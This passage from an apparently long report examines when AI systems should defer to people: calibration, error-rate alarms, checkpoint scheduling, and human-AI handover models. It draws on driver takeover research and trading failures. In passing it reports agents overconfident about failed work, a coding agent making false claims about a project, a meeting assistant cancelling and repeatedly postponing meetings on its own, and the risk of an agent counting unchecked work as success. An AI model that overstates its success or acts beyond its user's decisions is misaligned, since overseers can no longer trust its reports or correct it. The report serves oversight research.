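Training can improve these habits. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions, and it got better at asking them and at finishing tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on. Hathidara (2026, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*) trained a small agent to state its confidence at each step, and scored that confidence against whether the whole task succeeded. In a simulated household, the agent's average calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before.

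Calibration also matters when the helper is another AI. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a weaker model that hands a task to a stronger one when the expected benefit is large enough, and finds that the method's success depends on how well calibrated the weaker model is. When the helper is a person, attention is limited, so asking has a greater downside when several agents share that person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this problem.

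### Detecting that conditions have changed

Some problems may become visible only over a series of cases. If people check some of a system's work, they can use the results to detect a rise in its error rate. A standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which comes from factory quality control in the 1950s. It keeps a running score that rises after each error and falls slightly after each correct case, but never below zero. An alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold.

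Suppose a system normally makes errors in 2% of cases, and its owner wants to know if the rate rises to 8%. The size of each step depends on how much likelier the result is at the higher rate:

- An error adds ln(8/2), or about 1.39.
- A correct case subtracts about 0.063, because ln(92/98) is about −0.063.

About 22 correct cases cancel out one error. At the normal rate, an error occurs once in 50 cases, so the score usually falls back to zero before the next one. At an error rate of 8%, an error occurs every 12 or 13 cases, and the score climbs by an average of about 0.0528 per case. With a threshold of 4, the alarm goes off after about 76 checked cases (4 ÷ 0.0528). Halving the threshold would roughly halve the wait but cause many more false alarms.

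These counts include only cases that people have checked. If people check only one in ten, the alarm takes about 760 cases to sound. The system would make about 61 errors in that time, compared with about 15 at its normal rate. If people check nothing, the alarm never sounds because the score never changes.

Some human checking is therefore necessary even in calm periods, when it seems wasteful. Automatic feedback, such as a customer disputing a payment or a program failing a test, can replace part of it, but can arrive weeks late or miss the errors that matter most. A detector that monitors only the inputs needs no human answers and may react sooner, but it misses changes that leave the inputs looking the same.

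At least some of the cases that people check should be chosen at random. If they check only the cases that the system escalates, they learn nothing about its mistakes on the cases it handles with confidence.

### Signals from the person and the situation

The methods so far mostly estimate how likely the system is to be wrong. But the deferral rule also depends on the person, who may be tired or overloaded. Research on adaptive automation has concentrated on the person. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives an early list of signals that could trigger a change in automation. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* (de Greef and Arciszewski) uses a later version with five families of signals.

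| Trigger | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical events | A missile comes within a set range | Simple and fast | Ignores how busy the person is |
| Operator performance | A controller starts to miss signals | Based on what the person actually does | Often reacts only after performance has dropped |
| Physiology | Heart rate or brain activity changes | Works even when the person is only watching | Needs intrusive equipment and varies between people and days |
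| Models of the operator | Software predicts workload from the number of ships on a radar screen | Needs no sensors on the person | May not match the person's real workload |
| Combinations | Falling performance together with a high predicted workload | Less likely to be fooled by one ambiguous signal | More complicated to build |

The goal of most of this research was to give the machine more work when the person is overloaded. The same signals can also show whether a person is fit to take over. A pilot whose performance is slipping is more likely to make a mistake, and interrupting a pilot who is already handling an emergency is more harmful.

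Critical events are particularly useful triggers for calling in a person because they don't depend on the system's confidence. A company can require an agent to ask before it deletes a database, however high its confidence is. Parasuraman and colleagues describe the US Navy's Aegis combat system, whose rules the ship's commander sets in advance. In one mode, the system prepares a missile when an enemy aircraft reaches a specified range, but an operator still has to press the fire button. Designers kept the number of rules small so that mission planners could understand their consequences. The drawback of using critical events is that someone has to think of each one beforehand.

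The evidence doesn't clearly favour any one family. *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Le Blanc and Oxstrand, 2014) is a review of experiments, written for designers of nuclear control rooms. Most of the studies found that adaptive automation improved performance, but many compared it only with manual work, which automation usually beats anyway.

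Two methods did consistently well in the laboratory. One let operators delegate tasks from a prepared list. The other measured operators' engagement through their brain activity, and worked better when it gave them more to do as their engagement fell. This is some evidence for involving people more in quiet periods, although Le Blanc and Oxstrand considered the equipment too intrusive for a control room.

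Le Blanc and Oxstrand also report evidence against leaving the choice to operators. In one experiment, people did better when the computer imposed changes than when it suggested changes they could refuse, perhaps because considering the suggestions took extra work. This conflicts with the studies in which people did better when they had a say in the changes, so the best arrangement probably depends on the task.

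The research base is thin. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a US Army review, narrowed a decade of publications to 133 relevant articles, only 13 of which used adaptive automation. Most of the others were literature reviews, design specifications or discussions of what such a system might do.

Designers need a signal for the end of a change as well as the start. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes observe in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (2012) that researchers have paid less attention to the end signal, although autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly have contributed to accidents. They also describe triggers based on the task, the surroundings, the time and the place. For example, a driverless taxi could require human help whenever it leaves the streets where it was tested, and resume driving alone when it returns.

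### Wrong and confident

The hardest failure to detect is when a system is wrong but confident. Its high confidence prevents it from requesting human help, and the other triggers may not activate either if the case looks ordinary and the operator seems alert.

AI agents often overestimate their chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks and asked other copies of each model to estimate the chance of success. After reviewing the finished work, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average estimate of 77%, but the actual success rate was 22%. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% against an actual 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. Across all models and estimation methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks gave at least a 70% chance of success.

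Developers can correct the average by scaling the estimates down, but this doesn't show which tasks will fail. A model that estimates a 35% chance of success for every task, and succeeds at 35% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help in choosing which tasks to send to a person. Given one successful task and one failed task, GPT-5.2-Codex rated the successful one higher in its reviews only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

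Checking the model's confidence during the work didn't help much either. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell by similar amounts on the tasks that succeeded and the ones that failed. If a drop in confidence had triggered a request for help, people would have received many requests about work that was going well.

A second opinion from another model is of limited use. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs worked better. At roughly twice the cost, it cut the share of failed tasks that received a confident prediction of success from 72% to 45%, which is a worthwhile but partial improvement.

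People can find some of these mistakes through evidence from outside the system, such as a test it didn't write or a report from the road crew. De Greef and Arciszewski suggest another approach for warships, in which the crew and the computer each form their own picture of the ships and aircraft nearby, and the computer points out any differences. This is meant to warn the crew that their picture may be out of date, but a difference could equally be a reason to check the computer. The approach works only if the crew form their view independently, which takes time that automation was supposed to save.

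Randomly checking cases the system is confident about can find mistakes that nobody thought to look for, but it is slow when mistakes are rare. If the system is wrong in 1% of these cases, a reviewer who checks 300 of them has about a one in twenty chance of finding no mistakes.

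## How often should a person check, and when should control change hands?

A person who checks only when an AI system asks for help will miss the mistakes it makes with confidence, and in a long task those mistakes can spoil the work that follows. One remedy is a checkpoint, a planned point at which a person checks the work so far. Another is a handover, in which a person takes control from the machine and later gives it back. Timing matters for both because each takes up a person's attention, but mistakes caught late take more work to correct.

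### Where to put checkpoints

Suppose an AI agent is filling an online shopping cart in eight steps. A user who checks every step may save little effort compared with doing the shopping themselves. But if the user checks only at the end and the second step was wrong, the agent may have to redo seven steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for the schedule between these extremes that takes the least time.

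They began by watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." When something went wrong, they usually followed the same cycle:

1. **Confirm.** The user compares the result with what they asked for.
2. **Diagnose.** If it looks wrong, they go through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
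3. **Correct.** They tell the agent what to change.
4. **Redo.** They wait while the agent repeats the work from the wrong step onwards.

Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a formula for the user's expected time. Suppose the user knows that every step up to step i is right and will next check after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = C + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(i, m) × [D(i, m) + K + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

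The sum covers every step m, from i + 1 to j, that could be the first wrong one. The symbols have these meanings:

- C is the time the user takes to confirm the result.
- P(i, j) is the chance that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right.
- F(i, m) is the chance that step m is the first wrong one.
- D(i, m) is the time to look through the steps from i + 1 to m.
- K is the time to explain the correction.
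- R(m, j) is the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j.
- V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) for any choice of j, so it is the expected time left if the user puts every later checkpoint in the best place.

The last term is V(m − 1) because the user now knows that the steps before m are right, while the redone steps could be wrong again. A program can solve the formula backwards from the final step, where no time is left. It can leave out K when choosing the schedule, since the user has to explain each correction no matter when they find the error.

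### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues work through an example task with five steps, which the agent gets right with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The formula gives the following schedule.

| Last step known to be right | Best next checkpoint | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| None | After step 2 | 7.5 |
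| Step 1 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| Step 2 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| Step 3 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| Step 4 | After step 5 | 1.5 |

If all goes well, the user checks after step 2 and again at the end. The first row shows how the calculation works. There is a 49% chance that steps 1 and 2 are both right, a 30% chance that step 1 is wrong, and a 21% chance that step 2 is the first error. If step 1 is wrong, the user inspects one step, waits for the agent to redo two, and is back at the start. If step 2 is wrong, the user inspects two steps, waits for one, and continues from step 1. This gives:

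V(0) = 1 + 0.49 × 3.22 + 0.30 × (3 + V(0)) + 0.21 × (3 + 5.48)

Solving for V(0) gives about 7.5 units. Checking after every step would take about 9.0 units, and checking only at the end about 9.7. These totals leave out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any schedule.

The best schedule has an early checkpoint because the first two steps are the least reliable and an error there would affect every later step. In further simulations, Zhou and colleagues found that checkpoints should be closer together around error-prone steps, and further apart when confirming takes longer or when finding errors and redoing the work becomes quicker.

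### Updating the schedule

The success rates can change during a task, for instance when a website changes its layout. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an estimate from past tests and updating it with each new result. If α is the number of recorded successes and β the number of failures, the estimated success rate is α / (α + β). A program then recalculates the schedule for the remaining steps.

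A long record of good work makes the checkpoint schedule slow to react to a change. Suppose an agent has 9 successes and 1 failure on some kind of step, so its estimated success rate is 90%. The website changes, and the agent gets only two of its next five attempts right. The record is now 11 successes and 4 failures, so the estimate falls to 73% and the checkpoints move closer together. If the agent had started with 90 successes and 10 failures, the same five attempts would have lowered the estimate only to 88%.

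Zhou and colleagues leave open how much weight to give old results. An alarm for a rising error rate, such as CUSUM, could prompt a developer to give them less weight. Both the alarm and the agent's estimated success rate depend on verified results. If the agent counts unchecked work as successful, its estimated success rate will rise and its checkpoints will become less frequent, even if it is making more mistakes.

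### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people each supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Because the agent was simulated, the researchers could put the same kind of error in the same place under both schedules.

The tasks took 228.9 seconds on average with planned checkpoints, 13.54% less than the 264.7 seconds with a check at the end. With the checkpoints, people spent more time confirming results but less time looking for errors and waiting for the agent to redo work. Checkpoints reduced task time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred the planned checkpoints.

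The saving may differ in ordinary use, because every task in the comparison contained an error. Agents often make no mistakes, in which case extra checkpoints only add time. The schedules also relied on success rates from trials of older agents. In the simulations of a 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right, but only one check, at the end, when it got 99% right.

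Getting the number of checkpoints roughly right seems to matter more than placing them optimally. Zhou and colleagues simulated schedules with randomly placed checkpoints, ranging from about one checkpoint in total to one per step. Schedules with very few or very many checkpoints took much longer, but the best random schedules were only slightly slower than the calculated one.

The formula fits some tasks better than others because it assumes that the result is clearly right or wrong, that an early error spoils later work, and that a user who approves one step can trust all the steps before it. It also assumes that users find every error, but in the first study, with real agents, participants couldn't identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

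More seriously, the formula counts only time, so it treats sending a confidential email to the wrong person like any step the agent can redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include consequences besides lost time and require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

### When one mistake leads to another

In the checkpoint formula, a corrected agent is no more likely to make another mistake than it was before, but real mistakes may come in clusters. For example, a coding agent might misread a failed test and edit the wrong file, then use the misleading result to plan its next edit. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of when a person should take over and when the AI should resume.

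They distinguish state incidents, in which the AI gets a fact about the project wrong, from action incidents, in which it attempts something invalid. One real log contains both. A coding agent tried to open a script in the wrong folder, although it had already found the right one (an action incident). Three minutes later, it reported that part of the project's setup was missing, although that part was in the code it had inspected (a state incident).

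Yan and colleagues describe the risk with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the expected rate of further events. In their simulator, the expected rate of incidents of type i at time t is:

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + (1 − e) × Σ φᵢⱼ(t − s)

Here μᵢ is the background rate, which applies even if nothing has gone wrong before. The sum covers all past incidents, each with a type j and a time s. The function φᵢⱼ gives the extra risk from each incident, which shrinks over time. The person's checking effort, e, ranges from 0 to 1.

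For example, the background rate of state incidents in the simulator is 0.35 per unit of time. If nobody is checking, a new state incident adds 0.40, which raises the rate to 0.75. After 1.5 units of time, that increase has shrunk to an eighth of its original size, and the rate is down to 0.40. With a checking effort of 0.75, the incident would initially add only 0.10.

Each unchecked incident eventually causes an average of 0.5 more incidents directly. Those can cause others, so each incident that wasn't caused by an earlier one leads to about two in total, including itself. If the effect of past incidents on later ones is 1.5 times as strong, the total rises to four. Checking is therefore most valuable when incidents strongly affect one another, because it can prevent a whole chain of them.

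### Evidence from agent logs

Yan and colleagues tested whether real mistakes cluster by checking whether an agent's earlier mistakes help predict its later ones. They compared models that used this history with otherwise similar models that didn't.

One dataset, AgentLogs, records the work of coding agents on the software platform GitHub. The researchers fitted the models to some sessions and tested them on 78 others, which contained 52 incidents. The other dataset came from ODCV-Bench, a test in which agents carry out tasks with conflicting goals and constraints. It contained 9,017 decisions, 270 of which involved a failure such as a badly formed command.

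| Prediction | Gain from using history | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs, when incidents happen | 10.043 nats | 3.016 to 17.611 |
| AgentLogs, when they happen and of which type | 15.252 nats | 6.088 to 25.210 |
| ODCV-Bench, whether a decision fails | 4.227 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.894 to 7.044 |

The first gain is about 0.19 nats per incident. A nat is a unit for measuring how well a model's probabilities fit what happened. Here, using history made the observed timing about 21% more likely per incident under the model, which is a useful but modest improvement in prediction.

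The evidence is also fairly thin. Only 23 of the 52 AgentLogs incidents followed another incident in the same session. The researchers chose the larger test set after exploring the data, and with an earlier test set of 26 sessions, the 95% intervals included zero.

A difficult task could also produce a cluster of mistakes without any of them causing the others. This matters for handing control back, because the risk should fade once somebody corrects the first mistake if it caused the next, but will still be there after a quiet period if the task is too hard for the agent.

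### The cost of taking control

In Yan and colleagues' model, control moves between an AI that works alone and a person who works with AI suggestions. The person is more reliable but costs more. The aim is to make the following expected value as high as possible:

E[g(X_T) + ∫ (f(X) − C − κν²/2) dt − (η/2)[X]_T − χJ]

X is the quality of the project, f(X) is the value of progress along the way, and g(X_T) is the value of the finished work at time T. C is the operating cost, including checking. The η term penalizes instability, and the penalty grows as quality fluctuates and as incidents damage it. J is the number of handovers, each of which adds a penalty of χ. The remaining term, κν²/2, penalizes trying to switch quickly.

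The controller sets a handover rate, ν, rather than an exact moment. If the rate stays at 2, for example, the handover happens after half a unit of time on average. Yan and colleagues note that this suits decisions about who should supervise a project over a longer period. An emergency stop would need a separate mechanism.

In the simulator, having a person in control costs at least 3.25 per unit of time, and full checking adds 1.25. The AI's operating cost starts at 1.5, and each handover costs 0.20. Yan and colleagues trained a program to choose when to hand over and how much to check, then ran it thousands of times under different conditions.

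| Condition | Share of time under human control, AI starts | Share of time under human control, person starts | Average incidents, AI starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.4% | 58.4% | 5.40 |
| Past incidents have half the effect | 0.9% | 5.3% | 5.59 |
| Past incidents have 1.5 times the effect | 73.6% | 98.1% | 5.13 |
| Human control has a 25% lower fixed cost | 76.0% | 99.6% | 5.05 |
| Human control has a 25% higher fixed cost | 13.7% | 19.1% | 6.20 |

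When past incidents had a stronger effect, the person was in control for longer and there were fewer incidents in total. Higher human costs had the opposite effect. The share of runs with a burst of at least three incidents within one unit of time rose from 36.7% at the lowest human cost to 57.4% at the highest.

Switching control partway through also scored higher than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout. When the AI started, the program scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for the AI alone. When the person started, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for the person alone. A detailed memory of past incidents improved the program's score but didn't help programs trained with two other methods.

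All these control results come from a simulator designed so that checking reduces follow-on incidents. The agent logs support the idea that incidents cluster, but they don't measure how much a human check would help. The percentages also aren't a guide to staffing, because a modest error in estimating the fixed cost of human control could lead to a very different policy. In the simulator, a 25% rise in that cost cut human time from 46.4% to 13.7%.

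The model also leaves out detection delay, so its supervisor learns of each incident and its type as soon as it happens. In practice, a false claim about a project may go unnoticed for hours while other work builds on it. Yan and colleagues say that such delays could let incidents accumulate before anyone takes over and make steady supervision more valuable than waiting for signs of trouble. Their results are therefore most relevant where automatic tests or other checks reveal mistakes quickly.

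### Planning for a person who may not answer

A handover also requires the person to be available. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) addresses this problem in Electric Elves, a system of software assistants at the University of Southern California. Each assistant, named Friday, managed a researcher's meetings. If the researcher was running late, Friday had to decide whether to ask the researcher what to do, postpone the meeting or tell the other attendees to start.

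An early version of Friday learned from examples when to ask its user. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, even while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. As a result, one user's Friday canceled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake. Another user's Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because it didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

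Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers and actions that allow more time for the decision. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the software agent, and D is an action that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting. H(5)A means Friday asks its user, waits up to five minutes, and decides for itself if there is no answer. HDHA means it asks, postpones the meeting, gives the user more time, and then decides.

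To choose a strategy, Friday compares the quality of the user's decision with its own. It also considers how soon the user is likely to answer, how much waiting would harm the group, and the drawbacks of gaining more time. It should take the decision back when the expected harm from further waiting outweighs the benefit of having the user decide.

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 points more than Friday's, and the group loses 3 points for each minute of waiting. Postponing the meeting loses 3 points, but waiting then loses nothing for 15 minutes. If the user still hasn't answered by then, Friday decides. The table shows the value of each strategy compared with Friday deciding at once, assuming the user is equally likely to answer at any moment.

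| User's average response time | Ask and keep waiting | Postpone, then wait up to 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | +9 | +7 |
| 5 minutes | −5 | +6.5 |
| 1 hour | −170 | −0.8 |

Friday should wait for the first user, postpone the meeting for the second and decide alone for the third. Scerri and colleagues likewise found in their mathematical analysis that buying time helps most when the chance of a response is neither very high nor very low.

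The analysis also shows why the five-minute limit was wrong. If the cost per minute and the chance of an answer stay the same, waiting is as good a choice in the 50th minute as in the first, so Friday should either decide at once or wait for as long as it takes. A time limit makes sense if something changes, for example if the cost jumps once people arrive at the meeting room.

In the improved system, Friday recalculated its plan as the user moved around and the meeting approached. A very high penalty stopped it from postponing the same meeting four or more times. Users could also set firm rules, such as a ban on moving meetings to lunchtime. Over seven months, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. Scerri and colleagues report that its decisions were consistently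 sensible, although they didn't compare the old and new versions side by side.

### Why returning control needs a different threshold

To keep control from switching back and forth too quickly, engineers usually set a separate threshold for each direction, a technique called hysteresis. For example, a person might take over when the AI's estimated chance of success falls below 75% and return control only when it rises above 90%. Between those figures, whoever has control keeps it. With a single threshold of 80%, an estimate that wobbles between 78% and 82% could make control change hands every few seconds.

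Yan and colleagues' model shows that handover costs alone can justify a gap, even if the estimates are perfect. In a version of the model with full information, the best handover rate is:

ν = (value of the other mode − value of the current mode − 0.20) / 0.30

The rate cannot go below 0 or above 4. Each handover carries a penalty of 0.20, so the person should start taking over only when human control is worth at least 0.20 more than AI control, and the AI should start to get control back only when AI control is worth at least 0.20 more.

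The costs of switching may also differ between the person and the machine. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives a threshold of H / (H + A) for the person's probability of intervening, where H reflects the person's cost of switching and A the robot's. If H is 1 and A is 3, intervention can be worthwhile when that probability is as low as 25%. If H is 3 and A is 1, the probability has to be at least 75%.

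Two other papers analyse how hysteresis limits switching between modes in AI agents. *Eureka* (2026) shows that when both directions share a threshold, small errors in an estimate can make a system switch back and forth, and that using two thresholds limits the number of switches. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a gap between the thresholds can guarantee a minimum time between switches. For example, if the thresholds are 15 percentage points apart and an estimate can change by at most 5 points a minute, switches must be at least three minutes apart. The guarantee doesn't cover estimates that jump suddenly, as they might after a serious incident.

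Another reason for separate thresholds is that it takes more evidence to show that a system is reliable than to show that something is wrong. In the earlier CUSUM example, three errors in a row set off the alarm for a rise in the error rate from 2% to 8%. But a system with an 8% error rate still has a 37% chance of getting 12 cases in a row right. That chance falls below 5% only with a run of about 36 cases.

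While a person is in control, the AI may produce no results to judge. In Yan and colleagues' simulator, the risk from past incidents fades with time, so the AI becomes more likely to regain control after a period without incidents. This is reasonable if the danger came from a chain of mistakes that the person has interrupted. But if the cause was a redesigned website, an hour without incidents under human control doesn't show that the AI can now use the site.

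One solution is to let the system propose actions without carrying them out. *Calibrating World Action Models* (2026) does this with a robot that hands control to a stronger AI when its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold. After each action by the stronger AI, the robot's own software proposes the next action and estimates the chance of success again. The robot's software regains control only if the estimate reaches a second threshold, which is at least as high as the first. A human supervisor could use the same arrangement and compare the proposals with their own decisions.

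The evidence should also come from the conditions that caused the takeover. Waymo's June update, for example, didn't stop its cars from entering closed freeway lanes in the autumn. Ordinary freeway driving would have provided little evidence of whether the update worked, because most of it doesn't involve a closure.

A wide gap between the thresholds can leave control with the less suitable side for longer. In Yan and colleagues' simulator, doubling the handover fee raised the share of time under human control from 58.4% to 82.5% when the person started in control, but lowered it from 46.4% to 43.0% when the AI did. Designers can justify a narrower gap if they make handovers take less effort, for example by keeping an up-to-date summary of the work ready for whoever takes over.

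## What does waiting for a person cost when events move fast?

A person's help is worth less the longer a system has to wait for it. Under the deferral rule, a system refers a decision to a person when the person's lower error rate justifies the cost of asking. The rule treats that cost as a single amount, but when events move fast, it is more useful to split it into a fixed part, such as the person's pay, and a part that grows with every second of delay.

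### The break-even waiting time

Let c₀ be the fixed cost of asking, d the loss from each second of delay, and t the number of seconds the person takes. The system should then ask when

p_AI × L > p_H × L + c₀ + d × t

As before, p_AI and p_H are the chances that the system and the person are wrong, and L is the loss from an error. Solving for t gives the longest wait that is worthwhile:

t* = ((p_AI − p_H) × L − c₀) / d

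Suppose the system errs 10% of the time and the person 2%, an error costs $1,000, and asking the person has a fixed cost of $20. Asking reduces the expected loss by $80, which leaves $60 after the fixed cost. The system can then wait up to 60 seconds for an answer if each second of delay costs $1, but only 3 seconds if each costs $20.

The formula assumes that every second of delay does equal harm, so only the person's average response time matters. But many emergencies have a deadline. Waiting does almost no harm until the car reaches the barrier, and then it does a great deal. In these cases, the system needs an estimate of how often people miss the deadline, which the average response time doesn't provide.

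### How long drivers take to respond

The most thorough measurements of human response times come from research on cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. They measured the time from the request, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a test that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and in general drivers took longer to respond when they had more time available.

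Holding a phone or tablet added about 1.3 seconds to drivers' takeover time. Drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Someone who owns an automated car might go months between takeovers, so the slower first attempt is probably the better guide to real emergencies.

Nearly all of these studies used driving simulators, and their averages leave out anyone who never reacted. Drivers in real cars may be quicker. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' vehicles. They also point out that a minority of drivers need much longer than the average.

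Drivers can take back the controls before they understand what is happening on the road. Zhang and colleagues note that some drivers under time pressure responded fast but braked or steered dangerously. According to Lu, Happee and de Winter, drivers who have been looking away from the road need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. In *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, a simulator study by the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, people played a tablet game until the car signalled them to take over. Those with 4 seconds' warning looked at 29% of the places where a danger might emerge, and those with 6 seconds looked at 47%.

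Less urgent handovers can take longer still. Tan and Zhang, in *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers' Situation Awareness*, tested 31 people on leaving a freeway, which a car can announce well in advance. The drivers' situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds' warning, according to *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*. EE World Online reports that drivers in another study, by Eriksson and Stanton, took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent.

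The table applies these times to the $1,000 example and shows how much waiting for a person gains or loses compared with letting the system decide alone.

| Human response | Time | Delay costs $1 a second | Delay costs $20 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first touch of the controls | 2.7 seconds | +$57 | +$6 |
| Awareness regained after looking away | 7 seconds | +$53 | −$80 |
| Shortest warning in Tan and Zhang's best range | 16 seconds | +$44 | −$260 |
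| Slowest non-urgent takeover | 25.7 seconds | +$34 | −$454 |

If delay costs $1 a second, even the slowest driver is worth waiting for. At $20 a second, a driver has time to grab the wheel but not to understand the situation. The $6 gain is probably not real, because it assumes that the driver's error rate is already 2% when they first touch the wheel. If the rate at that moment is 8%, asking avoids an expected loss of only $20, and the fixed cost cancels all of that even before the cost of delay is counted.

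Designers therefore need to allow drivers more time than they take to first touch the controls. Liang and colleagues found that researchers suggest warning drivers 5 to 15 seconds ahead, which includes an average of 6 seconds beyond the takeover time. But drivers may ignore a very early warning because it can seem like a false alarm.

In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars signaled the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. A driver who relied on that signal would have almost no chance of responding in time.

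### When the machine has to act first

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls it upright and pulls up.

In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the F-16 went into a steep dive. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student to recover. The jet's automatic recovery system began to pull the aircraft up before the student regained consciousness. An approval step would have been useless, because the only person who could have given approval was unconscious.

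The system acts as late as it safely can. Its designers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. If it acted earlier, it would repeatedly take control from pilots who were flying low on purpose and about to pull up themselves. Pilots can also override it. People therefore exercised judgment over this system years before the emergency, when they had time to argue about what should trigger it.

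This approach suits ground-collision avoidance, which is simpler than most fast decisions because the danger is easy to measure and climbing is nearly always the right response.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, software at the US trading firm Knight Capital began flooding the stock market with unintended orders. According to a 2013 order against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and an obsolete function on that server started running again. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million, an average of about $170,000 a second.

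Knight's staff were at work and trying to stop it, but they didn't know the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which set off the obsolete function there too. In the formula, d was very large, and p_H was also high because staff were guessing under pressure.

An hour earlier, with the market still closed, a delay of several minutes to investigate would have cost Knight almost nothing. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

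### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published that September, focuses on the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. An automated program began selling about $4.1 billion of these contracts when investors were nervous, and other automated traders bought and resold them rapidly. From 2:41 pm, the E-Mini's price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

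At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and buyers returned. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

The timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Five seconds was too short for most people to work out what was going on, so the pause may have helped mainly by breaking a cycle in which each automated sale led to another.

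Other pauses that afternoon seem to have made things worse. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop after large price moves so that staff could assess the market before trading resumed. When these firms stopped buying, some shares had almost no buyers left and traded for as little as a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their levels moments before.

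The E-Mini pause stopped buyers and sellers at the same time, but each firm that paused on its own left a market that was still moving. Stopping is therefore a safe default only if the environment can function without the system.

### Slowing the machine down

If a system can slow the events around it, a person has longer to think. In the $1,000 example, suppose the person needs 10 seconds and each second costs $20. Waiting for the person is then $140 worse than deciding alone. If the system can first slow events at a cost of $15, and delay then costs only $1 a second, waiting is $35 better than deciding alone.

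A driverless car on an empty street can buy time by braking. A car in fast freeway traffic has less room to slow down safely, and a fighter aircraft in a dive has none. The meeting assistants in Electric Elves also bought time, by postponing a meeting while they waited for an answer.

A system can also keep working while the person decides, as long as it takes only steps it can undo. Suppose an emergency response needs 40 seconds of preparation and a commander needs 30 seconds to decide whether to go ahead. If the system prepares while the commander decides, the two take 40 seconds instead of 70, and the decision adds no delay. The Navy's Aegis system works this way when it prepares a missile but leaves the firing to an operator.

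### The Air Force's DASH experiments

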